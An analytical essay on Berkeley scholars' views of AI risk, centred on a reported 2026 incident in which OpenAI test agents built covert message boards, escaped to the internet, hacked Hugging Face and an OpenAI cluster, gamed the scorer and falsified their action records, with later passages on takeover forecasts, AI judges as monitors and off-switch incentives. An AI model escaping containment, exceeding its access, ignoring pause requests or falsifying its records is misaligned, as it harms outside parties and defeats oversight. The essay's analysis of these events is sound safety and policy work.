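Yoshua Bengio takes the difference between tools and agents as seriously as Gopnik does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, and could also act as a check on AI agents. Bengio agrees with Gopnik that a system without goals is possible and safer, but disagrees with her about what the industry is building. Neither his paper nor Russell's book was written as a reply to her.

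### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent worked inside its own isolated computer and had to break into a particular program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both barriers failed.

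1. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.
2. In early July the traffic crashed the store. Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had made a new board by a different method.
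3. Agents that were stuck on their tasks shared ways of reaching the internet and of cheating on the test.
4. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into its systems, using login details that people had left exposed online and security flaws that nobody had reported. They ran code on dozens of its servers.
5. Agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. An alert on 19 July finally led staff to the cause.

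The second account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages, too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

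METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so most never joined in. Most of those that did had mistakenly been given an impossible task, because the program they had to attack could not be exploited in the specified way.

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes, which would have been enough to pass. But some had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its code. So they looked for a way to fool that check, and METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did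 not include the check, so none of this raised the agents' scores.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as text while they worked, and it included objections. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. In another case, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Rogue agents or a badly built test

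The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two opposite accounts of these events. In one, hundreds of agents formed a primitive society and attacked the outside world. In the other, a company ran dangerous software in a leaky container, and the software predictably got out.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization". According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), this idea appealed to people because the messages were in English and looked eerily like a group of humans talking. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that such words distract from OpenAI's failures, and that "thinking" and "wanting" carry assumptions about sentience. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that the incident was "a total failure of the test environment". He compared the missing safeguards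 to a cut brake line on a car, and spoke of incompetence and negligence.

OpenAI's reports give this side plenty of support. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents shared one login to the package store. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings.

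The scoring was also at fault. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and describes the tasks as lacking "a safe exit". If giving up earns 0 and cheating passes even one time in a hundred, cheating scores better on average. A designer could award 0.1 for an honest report that a task cannot be done, so that cheating at that success rate would score worse. But then giving up would also score better than trying whenever the chance of an honest success was below 10%, and the test would understate what the models can do on the hardest tasks. Jordan studies this kind of problem in contracts, where money provides the incentive that the score provides in training.

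Still, a bad test explains how the agents got out better than why they tried. Nobody had told them to contact one another or attack Hugging Face. The model also mattered, since an unreleased research model drove the main attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the same test, played a smaller part. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them.

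Kaplan goes too far when he says it is completely false that the agents broke out, because they used previously unknown flaws to get past controls that OpenAI had built to hold them. He also calls the thousand agents a single program running many times over, which is roughly right for agents that used the same model. But this is not reassuring, because copies share the same faults. METR found agents with the same task teaming up with what they called "exact duplicates". In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) described agent swarms as a way of managing prompts. On 1 September he added a note saying that his account gave the wrong impression of how this attack worked.

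Some people who stress the agents' independence don't describe them as malicious. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, said the incident showed the most autonomy yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

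The two readings mostly answer different questions. Even if OpenAI is to blame for a badly designed test, the public still needs to know whether the agents are dangerous. OpenAI could learn how much the test contributed to the agents' behaviour by running the same models on a version with solvable tasks and credit for honestly reporting failure. If the agents then followed the rules, Kaplan and Olson would have the stronger argument.

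### The four steps after the break-in

The agents met the thermostat standard that Shalizi says language models fail. When staff wiped the message board, agents made another, and when staff closed one route to the internet, agents found a different one. Some of this may have been habit, since OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed, but a trained habit of getting around obstacles still fits the first step of the argument. The second step fits too, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted a measurement.

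The third step has partial support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the whole group. The claim about avoiding shutdown has less support. The falsified records served to fool the scorer, and activity on the board dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

On the fourth step, the agents were capable enough to get into two companies' systems, but people could still correct them. OpenAI stopped them once its staff understood what was happening. That took 68 days from the first note on the board, mostly because nobody put the warnings together.

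Farrell and Shalizi's doubts about consistency also hold up quite well. Agents interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. This disorder did not make Hugging Face's servers any safer.

The message board is awkward for Gopnik's account of large models as a cultural technology that people use. In this case, models used the technology, and they made it themselves out of a package store. An agent normally loses what it has learned when its task ends, but these agents left notes that preserved their discoveries and passed them on to other agents, which is what she says writing did for people. They also explored a real network that nobody had designed as a puzzle for them, and changed their methods in response to what they found. This comes closer to the condition she set for changing her mind than any of the games or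 blicket tests do, although people had still set the original task.

Jordan's view fits these events better in one respect, because no single machine was responsible. METR describes agents that divided up the work and developed words such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate it. At its most active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When his interviewer asked about researchers who expect to get economic behaviour without designing it, by putting many agents together, Jordan answered that this was "not a good way to think about engineering". The board is an example of what emerges that way, with trade and specialization but no rule that protected anyone outside it.

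His collectivist view therefore removes the risk argument's reliance on one superhuman machine without much weakening the argument. Researchers at Redwood Research similarly argue that unsanctioned coordination could prepare the way for a later takeover even if each agent aims only to complete its current task. For example, agents could leave a lasting foothold inside an AI company's systems or pass bad habits on to later models. This is a forecast, and nothing in July went that far. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

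The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. So the July attack was not an isolated case, but we can't tell how often such things happen without knowing how many times agents behaved as intended.

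Among the Berkeley scholars, Jordan has responded directly to the Hugging Face break-in, telling Cerf that he blames bad engineering practice. Neither Gopnik nor Farrell seems to have commented on it publicly. *AI as Social Technology* came out in May. Gopnik's essay in The Humanist Review was online by 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so their published arguments appeared before the strongest evidence against them became public.

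### Is the fear of superintelligence a distraction?

Farrell and colleagues write that the story of large models as superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems and opportunities. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that the golem story is "a distraction from the real worries". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which responds to a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, also warns that panic may drown out sober discussion. Farrell has complained that the debate centres on how soon AI will transform society and whether it will have an agenda of its own. None of them offers data on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to others.

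In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about its present effects on society or its benefits, and all then rated their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

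This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. But the participants read a few headlines once, and a worried person can easily report both concerns on a survey. Future risks are more likely to crowd out present ones in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how journalists covered the researcher Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". They gave his views a great deal of space and asked few questions about where those views came from. The linguist Emily Bender complained that the coverage ignored critics or confined them to a "sceptics box". That is the impression of people who felt left out, but a researcher could check whether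 coverage of other AI problems fell by counting articles about, say, biased software or unpaid authors in the months before and after Coxon resigned.

Olson and Kaplan make the narrower claim that talk of rogue agents hides the mistakes of the people in charge. The record of the break-in does not support this very well. OpenAI's reports described dangerous actions "that no human directed", but they also disclosed the warnings the company had missed, and Axios focused its story on those warnings.

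Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that young people hear from the field's leaders that AI will soon wipe out humanity or leave them with nothing to do, which he called "so demoralizing". The students he meets may well be demoralized, but he cited no survey and did not say how many had given up on a career because of such predictions.

Some measures would address both sets of worries. METR wants outside investigators to have broad access to AI companies, including their models and training data. Investigators with that access could also check whose writing a company had used, which Gopnik's proposal to pay creators would require. A treaty banning superintelligence, however, would not help a musician or someone a chatbot has libelled.

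The claim that worrying about dangerous AI agents is a distraction also cannot support the rest of the case against the risk argument. Attention to a real danger is not a distraction, so anyone who makes the claim must first show that the danger is unreal or remote.

### Markets and states as inhuman systems

Farrell and Shalizi also answer the fear of inhuman machines by arguing that people already live with them. In an essay that the economic historian Brad DeLong quotes in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, they compare markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy to shoggoths, monsters they say we have lived among for centuries.

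Many forecasters expect a Singularity, a moment when superhuman AI transforms human life. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies, which have no intentions, let millions of strangers cooperate, but they also destroyed older and more intimate ways of living and are often indifferent to what happens to individuals. Farrell and Shalizi find stories about machines that turn the galaxy into paperclips "not nearly weird enough" compared with what has already happened.

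This weakens the risk argument in one way, because societies have repeatedly survived powerful systems that no individual controlled and have partly restrained them through law and politics. If AI is another such system, restraining it is a hard but familiar task, and forecasts of sudden extinction have little historical support.

In another way, the comparison with markets undermines the reply that Farrell and Shalizi give elsewhere. If a market can do enormous harm and resist correction without intending anything, a large model could too, so denying that it has intentions does not show that it is safe. The coal and oil trade can heat the climate without anyone in it wanting that, and companies have fought carbon taxes for decades. Russell uses the same example for the opposite purpose, likening the fossil-fuel industry to a machine that pursued the wrong objective and outmanoeuvred the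 people who tried to stop it.

The history of taming is also less comforting than it sounds. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s before Congress created federal deposit insurance. People had years to notice that something was wrong, and the damage, though terrible, was not permanent. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's test built their second message board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers within three days.

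Markets and bureaucracies also depend on people, which gives everyone else some influence over them. Clerks leak documents, workers strike and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. A swarm of software agents has no people in it who could do these things. One of the agents at OpenAI did hesitate, and another agent responded with an order. For now, software still depends on people to run the data centres and pay for the electricity, and OpenAI's staff could turn the test off at any time.

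If the comparison holds, it supports ordinary institutions, such as inspectors, compulsory incident reports and officials with a duty to shut down an unsafe plant. On 27 June the people who could have stopped the run knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and a way into the network. They let the run continue, and no rule required them to stop it.

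## Working alongside AI safety researchers at Berkeley

Some researchers who want compulsory rules for AI companies work on the same campus as Gopnik. Stuart Russell, whose example of a coffee robot illustrates the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and computer scientist, works on making machine-learning systems reliable. Dawn Song, a computer scientist, specializes in security. All three have signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Yet Gopnik is an affiliate of Russell's centre, and Jordan has written papers with both Russell and Steinhardt.

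### What the safety researchers assume

Russell assumes that engineers build machines to achieve objectives, so a slightly wrong objective becomes more dangerous as the machines improve. Gopnik could accept this for a future robot but not for a large model. Jordan would object to starting with one machine and one objective, because he thinks the hard cases involve many people and machines with different objectives.

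Steinhardt writes in CHAI's member list, *Our People*, that human values are too complex to specify by hand, and asks how developers could infer them from data. He also asks how an agent should act when its estimate of those values is only approximate. Farrell and colleagues would reply that a large model is not an agent and does not act on values. Jordan would doubt that engineers need to know people's values in such detail, since a market can serve customers whose reasons nobody understands. But Steinhardt also lists the effect of large systems on "societal equilibria" among his problems, which is close to Jordan's subject.

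Dawn Song and James Evans co-wrote *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024), which states that language models have shown a capacity to think and act like human social agents. This is the assumption that Gopnik would dispute most. A year later, Evans co-wrote the Science article, which denies that large models are agents.

### Shared students and papers

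CHAI lists Gopnik, Steinhardt, Dawn Song and the sociologist Marion Fourcade as affiliates, but not Jordan. Its affiliates also include philosophers, economists and a political scientist, so the label shows contact more than agreement. Gopnik and Jordan both belong to the Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) lab, according to Jordan's home page, *Michael I. Jordan*. The lab's blog lists AI safety among the fields of that year's doctoral graduates (BAIR, 2026).

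Jordan's links to the safety researchers are mostly through students. Andrew Ng, who took his doctorate under Jordan, wrote *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) with Russell. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's behaviour what score they seem to be pursuing. Russell later proposed building safe machines that treat people's preferences as unknown and learn them by observation, an idea that grew partly out of this work. In 2002 Jordan, Russell, Ng and Eric Xing published a method for learning which things people regard as similar.

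More recently, Jordan and Steinhardt jointly supervised Meena Jagadeesan, who studied companies that compete by training models. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023), the three of them and Nika Haghtalab showed that better models can leave users worse off. In an invented example based on their reasoning, three companies each offer a chatbot that can give only one answer to a certain question. Users pick a chatbot that gives the answer they need, or any of the three if none does.

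- At first, 60% of users need answer A and 40% need answer B. If all three companies offer A, each gets a third of the users. A company that switches to B gets 40%, so one will switch, and every user can find the right answer.
- Later, better data lets the companies tell users apart more often, and the best single answer is right for 80% of them. A company that offered the other answer would get only 20%, less than its present third. All three give the same answer, and 20% of users get a wrong one everywhere.

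Each chatbot has improved from 60% to 80%, but the share of users who can get the right answer has fallen from 100% to 80%. Someone who tested one model at a time would see only the improvement. The result depends on users noticing which chatbot is right and switching to it, and they often cannot do this with medical or legal answers.

Gopnik has also worked with Aly Lidayan, whom CHAI lists among its doctoral students. With Kosoy and others, they compared how adults, children and software agents explore the computer game Crafter (2025). They tested three measures commonly used to reward machines for exploring. Two of them, variety of experience and empowerment, rose consistently with people's progress in the game, while the third, how much a player learns, did not.

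Russell and Gopnik both wrote chapters for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI, but neither responds to the other's chapter. Gopnik, Jordan and Russell do not seem to have debated one another in public. They have no obvious shared funders either. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start CHAI in 2016, while the John Templeton Foundation supported Gopnik's talk in Los Angeles.

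### Alignment as childcare

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik discusses the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that a machine's goals do not conflict with human ones. She describes it as a real problem about machines that are still far off. She adds that a milder version already exists in social media, where companies train software to hold people's attention and it does so by showing them things that make them miserable.

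She sees two difficulties with training a machine to adopt human goals. First, people often do things they would rather not do, such as scrolling through bad news instead of finishing their work. A program that used the inverse method on this behaviour might infer that they like bad news. Second, an intelligent being should be able to change its goals when the world changes, so greater intelligence may bring greater autonomy. She asks whether we want robots that suppress their own goals and persuade us that they are doing what we want.

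Many safety researchers also worry that a machine that only appears obedient would pass its tests. But they mostly try to keep machines correctable, while Gopnik's model is the parent, who passes on values and then lets the child revise or even reject them. This works with children partly because a child grows up slowly, among other people, and cannot copy itself. Gopnik does not explain how much of this freedom people should give a machine that is much more powerful than a child.

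Her proposal also differs from Jordan's mechanisms, which require only self-interest. She argues that contracts suit independent parties who trade off their interests, whereas carers extend their own interests to include those of someone who may have nothing to offer in return.

Gopnik's column fits poorly with the later claim that large models have no goals. She wrote that developers train GPT-3 with a simple goal, predicting the next words, and that a machine trained this way "keeps trying to fulfill that goal". She was describing the score used in training, which the finished model may not pursue. Safety researchers spend much of their time on this difference, because a model may finish training with aims that match neither the score nor the developer's wishes.

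She co-edited an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on caregiving, and Brian Christian, another CHAI affiliate, wrote an article for it. According to CHAI's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), he traced how alignment research has moved from simple rewards towards relationships that resemble care.

### Can groups of AI agents keep one another in check?

The Science article cites Lai and colleagues when it suggests building groups of different models that debate one another. In experiments that were also about safety, Lai and colleagues placed ten copies of Claude 2.1 in a simulated cocktail party. For 30 rounds, the copies could invite one another to talk, accept or refuse, and leave. They increasingly talked to the same partners, and the regular pairs drifted towards their own topics.

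Lai and colleagues then had agents play a game in pairs. Each agent starts with $100 and chooses how much of it to put in a pot, which grows by 30% before the two share it equally. If both put in everything, each ends with $130. If one puts in everything and the other puts in nothing, the first ends with $65 and the second with $165.

Agents that had not been to the party contributed $72.50 on average. Two pairs from the party contributed $87.80 and $97. The researchers then introduced a saboteur that always contributed nothing. After meeting it, agents that had not been to the party cut their contribution from $72.50 to $34, and the agents they played next cut theirs from $80 to $27. Agents from the party cut theirs from $100 to $79.75 in one group and $86.75 in the other, and their next partners did not cut theirs at all.

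The paper suggests that groups of AI agents might develop norms against bad behaviour, raise the alarm about dangerous agents and so help reduce existential risk. The evidence for this is thin. All the party agents came from one party, so playing the game 20 times doesn't show how another party would have turned out. The pair that gave $97 had never spoken to each other, while the pair that gave $87.80 had talked often, which fits poorly with the idea that conversation built the trust.

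The game also includes nobody whom cooperation could hurt, as Hugging Face was hurt when OpenAI's agents worked together. Lai and colleagues had warned that a group might fail to develop norms against malicious behaviour, and that members with many connections could mislead the rest. A better test would let two agents earn more by taking money from an outsider, and would measure whether the party made them more or less willing to do it.

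Evans, Gopnik's co-author, seems to have kept both views. Someone who thinks of markets as social technologies can study how a group of programs behaves without deciding whether each program has a mind. But if the group can resist or spread bad behaviour, Evans and Dawn Song are studying a risk that comes from what models do to one another, as well as from how people use them.

### Safety uses of the Berkeley methods

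#### Checking models with few human ratings

Jordan and his colleagues have evaluated language models with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few checked cases to correct many model predictions. In *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), Pierre Boyeau, Jordan and others combined human ratings with ratings by GPT-4, and their results were as precise as if they had collected up to 50% more human ratings. The paper measured how good the models were rather than how dangerous. No published safety evaluation seems to have used the method to estimate how often agents break rules.

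Someone might try this in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, where METR had far more transcripts than its staff could read. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 7% of 1,300 transcripts contain falsifications, and people read 100 chosen at random while an AI judge rates the other 1,200.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| People's 100 readings alone | ±5.0 points |
| With a judge that is wrong on 7 in 100 (five false alarms, two misses) | ±5.4 points |
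| With a judge that is wrong on 2 in 100 (both false alarms) | ±3.2 points |

The first judge is right 93% of the time, but it adds nothing because it makes as many mistakes as there are falsifications. The second is worth about 150 extra human readings. So a judge helps with rare behaviour only if its mistakes are rarer than the behaviour itself, and the most dangerous behaviour is probably the rarest.

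The method has another limit for the newest models. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, who is also a CHAI affiliate, proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

#### Inspecting companies that cut corners

The contracts that Jordan designed with Bates for drug trials assume that a company cannot secretly affect the test. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), Alireza Fallah and Jordan studied the case where a company can skip a costly safety step unnoticed. Suppose a contractor receives $10 million, saves $2 million by skipping the step, and loses the whole payment if an inspector finds out. A 20% chance of inspection removes the gain, because the expected loss is also $2 million. If the step costs $4 million, the client has to inspect 40%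 of the time, or pay $20 million and keep inspecting 20% of the time.

Fallah and Jordan found that the best payment rises when inspections or safety become more expensive. In their example with several contractors, it was best to spend the entire inspection budget on those that were cheap to inspect and leave many others uninspected. That would be a bad rule for AI, because the companies with the largest and most secret models would be the most expensive to inspect. No AI regulator has tried their theoretical model.

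#### Children's exploration and machines that help

Gopnik has been working with computer scientists on AI that learns by exploring as children do, according to the National Academy of Sciences. In 2025 she spoke at a machine-learning workshop on exploration (ICML, *Invited Talk by Prof. Alison Gopnik*, 2025). None of this seems to have produced a published safety result. An agent that explores as freely as a two-year-old would be harder to control.

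The closest safety use applies the same measure, empowerment, to the person a machine is helping. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du, Anca Dragan and other researchers, mostly at Berkeley, trained software to increase what a person can do instead of guessing what the person wants. Someone in a room with three locked doors can be in only one place, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. A robot that unlocks all three doors gives her four places, counting the room she is in, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits, without knowing which room she prefers. In the study, the software helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

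Such a robot would lose only a little by blocking its own off switch, which removes one of the person's options. If she can bring about 1,000 different outcomes and the robot prevents one, her empowerment falls from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 999, a loss of about 0.001 bits out of ten. The measure gives switching off a dangerous machine the same weight as opening a cupboard, so a designer would have to give the off switch extra weight.

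### Who signed the public letters

Russell signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, as Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported. Companies largely ignored the letter. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dawn Song and Steinhardt signed it, as did Russell, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

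Russell also supported the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. According to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), the organizers published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

Neither Gopnik nor Jordan appears to have signed any of these, and neither seems to have explained why in public. Jordan has complained of a debate that asks people to choose between "hype or hysteria", which may be why. But their theories don't determine whether they should sign. The 2023 statement does not mention agents or goals, and someone who thinks of a large model as a library could still fear that a terrorist will use it to make a virus. If Farrell and colleagues are right that large models cannot become superintelligent,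 the 2025 call would forbid nothing that exists. They could still object that it wastes lawmakers' time, or that officials might define superintelligence so broadly that the ban covers ordinary models.

### What each side asks of government

Russell has signed more specific demands than Gopnik or Jordan. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes a joint statement in which he and other scientists say they want governments to set red lines and to be able to immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which he and Dawn Song co-wrote with others, appeared in Science ten months before Gopnik's article.

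| | Gopnik and her co-authors | Jordan | Russell and his co-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Rules on responsibility, like those on libel | Contracts that make unsafe products unprofitable | Legal accountability for harm that developers could foresee and prevent |
| Testing | Requirements to meet before release | Statistical tests and independent auditors | Outside evaluation, with the developer proving safety |
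| Concentrated power | Action against it, and payment for creators | Markets that pay the people who supply data | A warning about AI in the hands of a few |
| More powerful systems | No ban | No ban | No superintelligence for now |
| Research | Social scientists working with computer scientists | A new engineering field | At least a third of AI research money for safety |

The first two rows are compatible with a single law that requires outside tests before release and holds the developer responsible for what the tests should have caught, whether the worry is libel or sabotage. The disagreement would be about how much proof to demand. If a system completes n tests without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system crosses a red line less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million clean tests,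 and even those would be worthless if the agent behaved differently under test. Jordan's contracts give developers greater rewards for stronger evidence, while Russell's co-signatories would keep the product off the market until the developer has proved its case.

Strict testing can also concentrate power, because a large company can pay for three million tests more easily than a small one. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt found an opposing effect in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024). An established company risks its reputation if its model misbehaves, so it has to give up some performance for safety. A newcomer attracts less attention and can give up less performance, which lets it compete with much less data. Exempting small companies from strict testing would preserve this advantage and keep the market open, but customers would get some of their models from the companies with the least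 reason to be careful.

The two sides compete most directly for research money. The joint statement calls on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to give at least the same share of their AI research funding to academic and non-profit work on safety and governance. Whether Gopnik's and Jordan's subjects would gain or lose depends on what counts as safety. Under a narrow definition, research on who pays the musicians, or on whether chatbots make culture more uniform, would have to compete for the rest of the money. The 2024 article calls for the same share for "safety and ethical use", which could include both topics.
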